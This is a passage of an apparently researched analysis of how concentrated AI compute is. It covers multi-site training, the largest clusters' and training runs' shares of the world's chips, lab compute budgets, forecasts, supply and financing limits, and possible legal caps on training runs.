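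The announcement came before both sites were running. In Epoch AI's data, Atlanta was running in October 2025, but Wisconsin had no operating AI chips at the end of January 2026. By mid-April it had about 450,000 H100e. Joint training across the two sites therefore could not have started before February, and in its descriptions of the network, Microsoft doesn't identify a model trained that way.

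Google has more experience with splitting training among data centers, though perhaps only over short distances. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centers, but that the number of sites and the distance between them are unclear. Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several buildings. Epoch AI suspects there were only two to four, possibly all on the New Albany campus, which would put the whole cluster at one site.

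In the best public test of long-distance training, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart in 2025. The model was about a sixth the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth.

Network companies now sell equipment for linking data centers, which they call "scale-across" networking. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) lists Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies working on it. Meta has built a petabit-scale network to connect the parts of Prometheus and has separate regional networks for longer distances. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a much smaller link, which carries 136 terabits per second between two data centers 83 kilometres apart. That is nearly three times the capacity of Epoch AI's single switch, but about 3% of the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for 2030.

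There is much less evidence of labs using such links for their largest models. In June 2026, Epoch AI still described training across campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below frontier scale. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest known training run of its time, may be an exception, but only if its data centers were on separate campuses. SpaceX's trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other sites shows that even fairly short distances can cause problems.

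Labs have good reasons to keep using single campuses when they can. Each long-distance link adds something that can fail during a run, and each additional site needs its own permits and skilled workers. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because it can run methods that need constant communication as well as those that don't. Epoch AI expects companies to get as much power as possible at each site and to spread a run across distant sites only when they have no better option.

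### Reinforcement learning over long distances

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because they don't all have to exchange gradients after every batch. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores its answers, and the lab adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, known as rollouts, and any site with a recent copy of the model can generate them independently.

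Suppose a lab updates a 16-trillion-weight model at one site and generates rollouts at several others. Sending one site a fresh copy of the weights through a 51.2-terabit-per-second link would take 2.5 seconds, but the lab might do this only every few minutes. Sending back a million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, at 32 bits per token, would take less than a hundredth of a second. The remote sites would sometimes use slightly outdated weights, which can make training less effective if the delay is too long, but they wouldn't have to wait for new ones.

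As labs do more reinforcement learning, they have less need to put all their training chips in one place. Generating artificial training data is also easy to divide among sites. Epoch AI thinks both favour training across several sites but warns that a new technique could reverse this. Updating the weights still benefits from a fast local network, so large campuses remain useful even if they handle a smaller part of each training run.

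### One site or a linked cluster

If several linked sites count as one cluster, the largest cluster's share of the world's chips can rise while the largest site's share stays flat. To show how much difference this could make, the next table adds up groups of sites with the same owner and compares them with the world's stock of chips. That stock was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and an estimated 49 million in late November 2026.

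| Sites | H100e, Dec 2025 | Share of stock | H100e, Nov 2026 | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single site | 470,000 | 2.4% | 1,112,000 | 2.3% |
| Microsoft's two Fairwater sites | 370,000 | 1.9% | 1,220,000 | 2.5% |
| SpaceX's two Colossus sites | 554,000 | 2.8% | 1,390,000 | 2.8% |
| Amazon's Indiana and Mississippi sites for Anthropic | 680,000 | 3.4% | 1,500,000 | 3.1% |

The November totals for Microsoft and Amazon are approximate because they include some of Epoch AI's June figures, one of which was a projection for September. Microsoft's pair gained share while the largest single site did not, and by November the pair was slightly bigger than Colossus 2. Amazon's group, the largest in the table, did not gain share. Even if all these sites were linked, the data would not show a clear rise in the largest cluster's share in 2026.

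The share could rise much more in the future. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's largest site, Abilene, had 1.3% of the world's chips, while OpenAI used 8.7% across all its sites. If it could use all those sites for one training job, its largest possible cluster would be about seven times the size of Abilene. It would still need some of those chips to serve customers, but it would have far more freedom to choose how many to use for training.

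Linking sites would also increase the effect of consolidation on the largest cluster. In the hypothetical merger, the largest site stayed at 5% of the world's chips. If the two labs could link all their sites, the largest possible cluster would double from 20% to 40% once they connected their networks.

With the available data, researchers can test only the narrower reading, in which a cluster is a single site, because satellite images don't show the networks between sites. Announcements of new fiber show that a company could link its sites, but not how often it does. To test the broader reading, in which a cluster can span several sites, researchers would need labs to publish how many chips worked on one job and where they were, as xAI did for Colossus 1 in early 2025.

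## How much of a lab's compute goes into one training run

In 2024, OpenAI spent about 7% of its compute budget on the final training runs of the models it released. The largest of those runs probably used between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's chips, but only for three to five months. The largest run with a public estimate, xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 0.3% of the computing that the world's AI chips could do in a year.

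### Research and customers

Labs divide their compute between serving customers and research and development (R&D), which covers experiments as well as final training runs. The table gives five sets of figures for spending on each, including two for OpenAI in 2025.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
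| OpenAI, 2025, from press reports | about $9 billion | $8.8 billion | 51% |
| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess part of the R&D total, because OpenAI counted $1 billion of research compute as one portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years. Assuming four would raise the R&D share to 80%.

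Epoch AI describes OpenAI's compute in 2025 as split roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers, but audited accounts suggest that R&D took more. Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for R&D that year and $6 billion for the cost of revenue, which is roughly the cost of serving customers. These payments leave out OpenAI's other cloud suppliers. The $6 billion may also include Microsoft's cut of OpenAI's revenue, in which case serving took even less. By either account, serving customers took a larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024.

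Anthropic's public accounts for 2026 don't show how it divides its compute, because they combine R&D and serving in one line. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts that line at $18.8 billion for the first nine months, on revenue of $33.2 billion. In 2025, serving alone cost Anthropic about 60 cents per dollar of revenue, by Epoch AI's figures. At that rate, serving would have cost $19.9 billion in those nine months, more than the whole compute bill, so it must have become cheaper relative to revenue. R&D gets 47% of Anthropic's compute spending if serving now costs 30 cents per dollar of revenue, and 29% if it costs 40 cents.

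The split between training and serving customers can also change from hour to hour. Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

### Final runs

Most R&D compute goes into work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Multiplying by the R&D shares above gives about 7%, 12% and 18% of each company's total compute spending. These figures cover all the models a company released in about a year, so a single run took a smaller share.

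The final runs' share is probably higher when measured in computing operations instead of dollars. Experiments leave chips idle more often, because jobs fail and researchers need time to fix them or decide what to try next. If OpenAI's final runs used its chips twice as efficiently as its other research did, they would account for 17.5% of its R&D computing operations, compared with 9.6% of the money.

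A run's share of a lab's chips while it lasts can be much higher than its share of the year's compute. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which would have cost around $400 million, or 6% of OpenAI's compute spending that year. But OpenAI had only about 200,000 H100e in the middle of 2024, judging by its power figures, so the run would have occupied 20% to 50% of its chips. (OpenAI's spending suggests a larger fleet, which would lower both percentages.)

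The size of a training cluster depends more on the share of a lab's chips that one training run uses at a time than on the share of the lab's compute it uses over a year. The yearly share is better for judging how large a training run the world's chip supply could support.

### Why labs don't put everything into one run

Labs run experiments before a large training run because a mistake in the large run is very expensive. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying in 2025 that a lab wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to the big run. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and Josh You estimated in the same article that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up around half of them for three months. He said this would have been "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI needed those chips for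 experiments and customers.

Serving customers pays for some of the research. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI earned $6 billion in the four months when GPT-5 was its main model, and spent about $4 billion on the compute to serve its users. But free users took 40% to 50% of OpenAI's serving compute in 2025. OpenAI could in principle move the chips that serve them to training, but it would lose people who might later pay or see advertisements.

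A lab could also make a run bigger by letting it last longer. But while a run continues, better chips and training methods become available, and a lab that had waited could have used them from the start. Suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a certain date. If it starts *d* years before then, with the methods and chips of that day, the value of the run is proportional to:

*d × e^(−rd)*

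The value is highest when *d* = 1/*r*, where *r* is the rate at which methods and chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that each year better algorithms make training three times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. That makes *r* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty about the rates of progress gives a range of 6 to 14 months.

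Frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. At that pace they would reach the limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's 90% interval spans August 2025 to September 2029. After that, labs could make runs bigger only by using more computing power at once. For a run to grow fivefold in a year, its cluster has to become about 3.6 times as powerful if the run also lasts 1.4 times as long, but five times as powerful if its length stays the same. This would push up the largest cluster's share of the world's chips even without consolidation, if labs still wanted runs to grow that quickly.

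### The largest known run

xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, by Epoch AI's estimate. Chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100e by the middle of 2025, when xAI released the model. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and manages 40% of that in practice, then:

*world capacity = 12 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year*

*Grok 4's share = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.5 × 10²⁹ ≈ 0.3%*

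Different assumptions could change this estimate by about a factor of two in either direction. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and almost twice as many on 8-bit numbers, the speed used to define the H100e. Using the 8-bit speed would halve Grok 4's share. If chips typically manage only 25% of their full speed, the share rises to 0.5%. It also rises if we use the year before Grok 4's release, when the world had an average of about 7 million H100e.

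No larger run has a public estimate, so any figure for 2026 is hypothetical. One candidate is Grok 5, which SpaceX was training at Colossus 2 in May 2026, according to a passage from its S-1 quoted by Willison (2026). Colossus 2 had about 556,000 H100e that spring, before the June expansion. If SpaceX had used all of them for three months, instead of renting some to Anthropic, the run would have used about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

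The next table repeats the calculation for Grok 5 and two other possible runs, using the average number of chips over the year in question. The larger of the two is sized on the assumption that the biggest run has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4. The smaller is 10²⁷ FLOP, which You told Transformer he did not expect any lab to reach before 2027.

| Run | FLOP | World's chips, yearly average | Share of a year's capacity |
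|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, year to July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7 million | 0.6% |
| Grok 5, if it had all of Colossus 2 for three months, year to June 2026 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 21 million | 0.7% |
| A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, year to November 2026 | 10²⁷ | 31 million | 0.3% |
| A run on the fivefold trend, year to November 2026 | 4.8 × 10²⁷ | 31 million | 1.2% |

The largest run's share of world capacity could have halved or doubled between Grok 4 and late 2026. Either way, about 99% of the world's AI computing went to something other than the largest run.

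Grok 4's share of the world's chips was higher while the run lasted. If the run took three months at the same 40% efficiency, it needed about 160,000 H100s, which is four-fifths of Colossus 1 and about 1.6% of the chips sold worldwide by spring 2025. xAI hasn't published the run's length, and a longer run would have needed fewer chips.

Larger sites don't necessarily lead to larger runs. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Colossus 2, which has had 1.1 million H100e since June 2026, could repeat Grok 4's training in about 13 days at the efficiency assumed above. A lab with that much capacity might prefer many experiments and several medium-sized models to one giant run.

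### Would fewer rivals mean larger runs?

Competing labs duplicate a lot of work, so a merger could free chips for a larger run. In the invented merger, each lab had 2 million H100e and used 300,000 of them, or 15%, for its biggest run. If the merged lab replaces the two runs with one twice as large, the run's share of the world's chips doubles from 3% to 6%, but the run fraction is still 15%. To raise the fraction, the lab has to take chips from other uses. Suppose each lab had used 700,000 H100e for experiments, and half of the combined experiments are duplicates. Cutting the duplicates would free 700,000 chips, and moving them to the big run would bring it to 1.3 million, or 32.5% of the lab's compute. The lab might well use the freed chips for new experiments instead, since frontier researchers have many more ideas than they can test.

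Some evidence suggests that competition has made runs smaller. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though its R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this partly to new methods in post-training, the stages after a model's initial broad training. These methods let a lab get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the initial training. OpenAI could have applied them to a larger model, but this would have taken more time and experiments, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. With fewer rivals, OpenAI might have waited and trained a larger model.

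This is one decision by one lab, and Epoch AI inferred the reasons from outside the company. OpenAI may also have had too little good data for a larger post-training run, or wanted a model that was cheaper to serve. Epoch AI also expected the effect of the new methods to be temporary, with labs returning to larger runs within about a year as post-training became expensive.

Competition also gives a lab less time to earn back the cost of a model. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI made about $2 billion from GPT-5 and its other models in four months, after paying for the compute to serve them. It had spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before GPT-5's release. At the same rate of profit, OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover that sum, but Google had an arguably better model within three months. A lab with fewer rivals could sell each model for longer, which would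 make a more expensive training run worthwhile.

The same lab would have less reason to hurry, however, because it could keep selling its old model and put off the cost of a new one. Anthropic's S-1 is some evidence that rivalry keeps labs investing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. But a company has reasons to tell investors that it must keep spending, and automated research could increase the compute used for experiments more than the compute used for any one training run.

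xAI's record suggests another way that consolidation could make the largest run smaller. At the end of 2024, xAI had the least compute of the five leading American labs by the median estimates, around half as much as OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It still carried out the largest known runs of 2025. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force" its way to a result, spending money on scale where other labs worked on better algorithms. Grok 4 wasn't clearly better than models that had taken less compute. A newcomer trying to catch up may be more willing than an established lab to bet most of its chips on one model, and it has fewer customers to serve in the meantime. If consolidation had removed xAI before 2025, the largest known run of that year would have been Claude Opus 4's, which Epoch AI tentatively puts at less than a third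 the size of Grok 4's.

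## What models and forecasts say about the coming years

In published forecasts, the leading labs use a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years. Construction plans for the biggest sites suggest that the largest site's share will change less. If those sites open on time and the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the largest will hold a little under 3% of it in January 2028, about the same share as Colossus 2 at the end of November 2026. SpaceX could push the share above 5% much sooner, only if it meets Elon Musk's latest schedule for Colossus 2.

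### Epoch AI's 2024 model of one huge run

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether it was technically possible for training runs to keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the most power and chips one company could gather for one run, assuming throughout that a company could get between 10% and 40% of the available supply.

The power estimate shows how the assumptions combine. US data centers of all kinds had about 40 gigawatts of capacity, and 15% growth a year would bring them to about 90 by 2030. Other uses, such as ordinary internet services, would need 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the company with the largest share would have 33% of the AI capacity and could give 80% of that to training when it started a large run:

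*33% × 80% ≈ 26%*

*30 gigawatts × 26% ≈ 8 gigawatts*

The 33% developer share and the 80% run fraction are both measured in power and cover only the United States. Multiplied together, they give 26% of American capacity. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so 26% of American capacity is about 19% of the world's.

Both percentages are well above what the industry has done so far. The largest lab probably used 9% to 15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, which would be 12% to 20% of the American total if all its chips were in the United States. Training GPT-4.5 used 20% to 50% of OpenAI's chips. Multiplying those ranges gives 2% to 10% of American capacity for one run. Epoch AI justified the 80% by arguing that a company can use new capacity for training first and for serving customers later, but labs now struggle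 to serve the customers they already have.

Epoch AI's forecast of total supply was too low. Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kilowatts per H100e. If the rest of the world's installed chips use about as much, those in the United States were drawing roughly 24 gigawatts in late November 2026, already most of the 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected in 2030. A training run could therefore reach 8 gigawatts by the end of the decade with a much smaller share than 26%.

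The study also expected the largest single campuses to have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, or 3% to 17% of American AI capacity. An 8-gigawatt run would not fit on any of them, so even in a model where one company has a third of the supply, the largest run grows by spreading over several sites.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, came with a separate *Compute Forecast*. In it, Dean (2025) projected that the world's stock of computing power would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The leading company's share would rise from about 5% to 20% over the three years to December 2027. Dean assumed for illustration that the leader would be OpenAI.

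In 2027, the leading lab would use about 20% of its compute for training runs, 35% for experiments and 20% for generating artificial training data. The lab would have about 20% of the world's compute, so if all its training compute went into one model, that run would use about 4% of the world total. Dean considers this breakdown more speculative than the supply figures, because it depends on the scenario's assumption that AI will be automating much of the labs' research by then.

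The next table compares the forecast with later estimates. Dean gives the leader's share only for the start and end, so the values in between are calculated by assuming steady growth. The range for OpenAI at the end of 2026 is based on an assumed three- to fourfold increase in its computing power during the year.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million |
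| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | about 53 million, extrapolated |
| Leading lab's share, end of 2025 | about 8% | 8.7% |
| Leading lab's share, end of 2026 | about 13% | 10–13% |
| World spending on AI data centers, 2026 | $600 billion | approaching $1 trillion a year |

So far the leading lab has roughly matched Dean's forecast, but its share of the world's AI compute will probably be below the predicted 20% at the end of 2027. OpenAI expects its data center capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts that year, according to Epoch AI, which uses 12 gigawatts as an example. Dean expected the leader to have 10. Depending on how efficient the chips are, 12 gigawatts would run 14 to 22 million H100e, a range that includes the 20 million Dean forecast. But at recent growth rates the world will have around 134 million H100e by then, a third more than Dean expected, so OpenAI's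 share would be 11% to 16%. Dean may have overestimated the leader's share despite predicting its compute correctly, because everyone else has bought so many chips.

The figure of a fifth has less support. OpenAI's final training runs accounted for about 7% of its compute spending in 2024. A fifth would be almost three times that share, even though Dean expected labs to shift compute away from initial training. Dean's category may include more than final runs, which would explain some of the difference.

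### When the leading labs run out of room to grow

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI worked out how long the two biggest independent labs could keep growing faster than the industry. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. His illustration starts them at 20%, with their compute growing fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold:

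*share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t*

The share doubles from 20% to 40% in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. It would reach 100% in 5.6 years, so the labs' growth has to slow to the world's rate before then.

The dates change a lot with the growth rates.

| Labs' growth per year | World's growth per year | Years until 40% | Years until 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 |
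| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 1.7 | 3.4 |

Judging by the growth of the labs' spending and of the world's stock in 2026, the pair is somewhere between the second and third rows. They would therefore take between three and almost eight years to reach 80%, and changes in the price of computing power add to the uncertainty.

The largest lab's share of the world's AI chips can't rise for as long if other labs grow as quickly. The five leading American labs had about 38% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, allowing three months for installation. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, they would be using every chip by spring 2029. In practice they would stop well short of that, because they can't take over the chips in China, and Meta and Google won't give up the chips they use to choose advertisements.

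The illustration does not specify how each lab's chips are divided among sites. If OpenAI and Anthropic each reached 40% of the world's compute, and one of them kept 39% of its chips at its largest site, as Anthropic did in December 2025, that site would have 16% of the world's stock. If the lab kept 14% there, OpenAI's fraction, the site would have about 6%.

Even the lower figure is implausible for one site. A stock of 20 million H100e that tripled every year for five years would reach 4.9 billion. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 28% a year, each H100e would then need about 0.25 kilowatts, and the whole stock about 1,200 gigawatts. That equals the capacity of all US power plants at the time of Epoch AI's 2024 study. A site with 6% of the chips would need around 70 gigawatts. Meta plans 5 gigawatts for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, one of the largest planned anywhere (Sweezy,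 2026, *Meta Expands Louisiana AI Data Center Into A $50 Billion Megaproject*).

So the two labs could reach 80% of the world's compute only if they spread their share over a great many sites, or if growth in the world's compute slowed sharply. In the first case, the largest site's share could still fall despite heavy consolidation.

Josh You expects that once the labs have absorbed most of the supply of AI chips, they could keep growing their compute fourfold a year only if the whole industry's spending more than doubled annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the labs' compute would grow only as fast as world supply. A lab could then raise its share only by taking share from another lab, and the share held by its largest site could grow faster than the lab's own only if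 that site held a growing fraction of the lab's chips.

### Chips, memory and money

Chip supply could slow the labs before they reach that ceiling. In Dean's breakdown, each chip's efficiency improves 1.35-fold a year and the number of chips grows 1.65-fold, so supply grows about 2.2-fold a year.

Two manufacturing steps, advanced packaging and memory production, determine the second number. In advanced packaging, a factory joins the processor and its memory so that data can move between them very quickly. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of this packaging. The memory is made of stacked chips called high-bandwidth memory, and the South Korean company SK Hynix makes about 60% of it. Capacity for both reportedly grew 2.5-fold in 2024, but the companies planned to expand only about 1.6-fold a year after that. Dean assumed they would beat their plans and double capacity each year, then divided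 by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package and need taller stacks of memory.

Supply has since grown slightly faster than this, about 2.5-fold a year by Epoch AI's count. But memory's share of chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This could be a sign of shortage, though newer chips also carry more memory.

Sales forecasts don't yet show a slowdown in 2027. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, more than tripled its AI chip revenue in the year to its third quarter of 2026. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, has said the AI business might double in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, twice the revenue means about 2.6 times the computing power. Dean expects growth to slow after 2027, because AI chips will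 by then be using a large part of TSMC's most advanced production lines. In that forecast, growth in the number of chips falls from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold, and growth in computing power falls to about 1.7-fold.

A chip shortage slows growth in the world's total stock as well as at the largest site, so it doesn't necessarily reduce that site's share. If the world's stock grew only 1.7-fold a year, a site that stopped expanding would take 16 months to lose half its share, instead of about nine. The effect on new sites depends on who gets the scarce chips. Labs that have signed contracts years ahead are likely to do better than small cloud companies, and that would raise the leading labs' share.

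Money is the other possible limit, and sources disagree somewhat about how close it is. Epoch AI reports that by mid-2026 the five hyperscalers were on track to spend more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. Further growth therefore depends increasingly on borrowing. In its introduction to a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck and puts the investment needed by 2030 at nearly $7 trillion.

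Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit for the leading labs. It traces almost $50 billion of debt behind a construction program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest protected portion, $24 billion, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that is unprotected and repaid last.

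These two views can be reconciled. Anthropic could borrow on good terms because much richer suppliers backed the loans. A smaller cloud company or a new lab may not find such a backer, so tight credit would tend to favor consolidation. Broadcom and its partners say the same arrangement could support more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs through 2028, but lenders have not yet seen how the first deals perform.

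The financing also affects where the chips go. Five separate projects have borrowed $15.2 billion to construct buildings for Anthropic with a combined 1,428 megawatts. The largest has 430 megawatts, less than half of what Colossus 2 had in June. Using several developers let Anthropic obtain sites, permits and grid connections in parallel. Anthropic's share of the world's compute will rise as these sites open, but none is close to the size of the world's largest.

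### The next record sites

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, which then had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, until the second half of 2027. It projected that Google's Goodnight site would reach 2 million in October 2027, a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach 3.5 million in November, and Hyperion would reach 3.7 million at the start of January 2028. A later Epoch AI page, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, projects 5.1 million for that site in the last quarter of 2028.

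Dividing each site by the expected stock on the same date gives its share:

*share = site's H100e ÷ (49 million × g^t)*

Here 49 million is the estimated stock on 27 November 2026, *g* is its annual growth and *t* is the number of years since then. Josh You expects hyperscalers' spending to grow about 70% a year, which suggests computing power will grow two- to threefold, so the table covers that range.

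| Date | Largest site | H100e | Share if stock doubles yearly | Share at 2.5-fold | Share at 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of September 2027 | Colossus 2, no further expansion | 1.48 million | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| End of September 2027 | Colossus 2, as projected in August 2026 | 1.82 million | 2.1% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Mid-November 2027 | Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | 3.7% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
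| January 2028 | Hyperion | 3.7 million | 3.5% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| November 2028 | Stargate New Mexico | 5.1 million | 2.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% |

If Colossus 2 stayed at its June 2026 capacity, the largest cluster's share of the world's AI chips would fall from 3.5% in that month to about 1% by September 2027. The expansion listed at the end of November raises that low point slightly. The share then recovers to around 3%, which is still below its June 2026 level unless growth in the world's stock of chips slows to about twofold a year. Between June 2026 and January 2028, the largest planned cluster grows about 2.2-fold a year, more slowly than the world's stock is growing now.

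The figure in the last row is probably too low, because a company can build a very large site in under two years, and one that nobody has announced yet could be the largest by late 2028. Epoch AI reviewed the known candidates and concluded that the size of the largest cluster is unlikely to grow faster through 2028 than its past trend of 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach about 5 million H100e in January 2028, or 4% of the world's AI chip stock.

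Construction delays could easily cancel the recovery. Of the large sites in the June projections, Abilene reached a million H100e on schedule in November 2026. Prometheus was supposed to have a million by October but had 770,000 at the end of November. Cedar Rapids was supposed to have 990,000 by mid-November, which would have made it the third-largest site in the world. Later that month it was not among Epoch AI's top five, the smallest of which had 637,000.

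Hyperion's timetable is especially demanding. In the June data, it goes from no chips running on 1 December 2026 to 3.7 million H100e 13 months later. Colossus 2 took 16 months to reach 1.1 million from an empty site. If Hyperion opened six months late and the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year, its share of that stock on opening would be 1.8%. Sweezy puts the cost at over $50 billion, which presumably leaves out most of the chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a full 5-gigawatt site would cost about $190 billion.

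SpaceX may make the whole table out of date. In late September, Musk said that Colossus 2 had 550,000 Nvidia chips running and would add 220,000 that weekend, another 220,000 by the end of November and 220,000 more by the end of December (凤凰网, *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心*, 2026). That would bring the total to 1.21 million chips, or about 3 million H100e. On 6 December, Winer's *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* (2026) reported Musk's statement that the site would roughly double from 1,246 megawatts within about 30 days, which implies a similar total. The site would then have around 5.5% of the world's stock, by far the highest share since the boom began.

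Colossus 2 will probably reach 3 million H100e later than January 2027. Musk's September timetable implied 990,000 chips at the end of November, equal to about 2.5 million H100e, but Epoch AI listed 1.48 million H100e. In August, after examining the site's building plans and cooling equipment, Epoch AI projected 1.8 million H100e for early 2027 and expected the third building to be finished only in late February. SpaceX is also building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring all the chips fully online (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*), so the chips may arrive before there is enough electricity to run them all. If the site reached 3 million H100e in July 2027 instead of January, its share would be 3.6%, about the same as in June 2026.

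A large expansion of Colossus 2 would be poor evidence that having fewer frontier labs makes the largest cluster bigger. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five leading labs at the end of 2025, and its site stands out because its parent company, SpaceX, puts nearly all its compute in one place. The expansion would also add little to the size of a training cluster if SpaceX keeps dividing the site among several labs.

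### Pooling compute in one project

Governments or labs that pool their compute could consolidate it much faster than the market would. Dean projects that China will keep about 12% of the world's compute through 2027 while gradually bringing it together in a single national effort.

A project with 12% of the world's AI compute would have a larger share than OpenAI did at the end of 2025. Estimates suggest China has somewhat less than 12%. Epoch AI finds that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. Estimates of what Chinese companies own are lower still. If a national project had 10% of the world's compute and used a fifth of it for one training run, that run would use 2% of the world's compute.

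China would still lack a large site, since Huawei's data center in Horinger has only about 80,000 H100 equivalents. The country could formally pool its chips in a day, but it would have to link many sites or move the chips to a new campus to train one model on a large share of them.

The five leading labs had 38% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025, which is a rough upper limit on what a joint American project could have used. If the project had put 20% to 50% of those chips into one training run, the same share of its own chips that OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, the run would have occupied 8% to 19% of the world's chips. Epoch AI's 2024 model implies a share near the top of that range for a single company's run. To match the share of the world's compute that the model assigns to one developer, a company at the end of 2025 would have needed the combined compute of the two or three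 largest labs.

As in the hypothetical merger, pooling would not enlarge the largest site at first, and the joint project would inherit the labs' customers. A government in a hurry might cut off those customers to free more chips for training, but a company that depends on their payments would be very unlikely to.

### Rules that limit large training runs

There does not seem to be a published estimate of how a legal limit on training would change the largest cluster's share. The effect would depend heavily on what the law restricted.

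A legal limit on the size of training runs could shrink the largest run's share of the world's AI computing capacity while the largest site's share kept rising. Suppose governments banned runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the compute used for Grok 4. A run of that size would take about 0.3% of the world's yearly capacity in 2026 and, with supply growing 2.5-fold a year, about 0.05% in 2028. The ban wouldn't stop anyone from building a larger cluster. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, Colossus 2 could finish the largest legal run in about 20 days, and its owner could use it to run experiments and serve customers the rest of the time.

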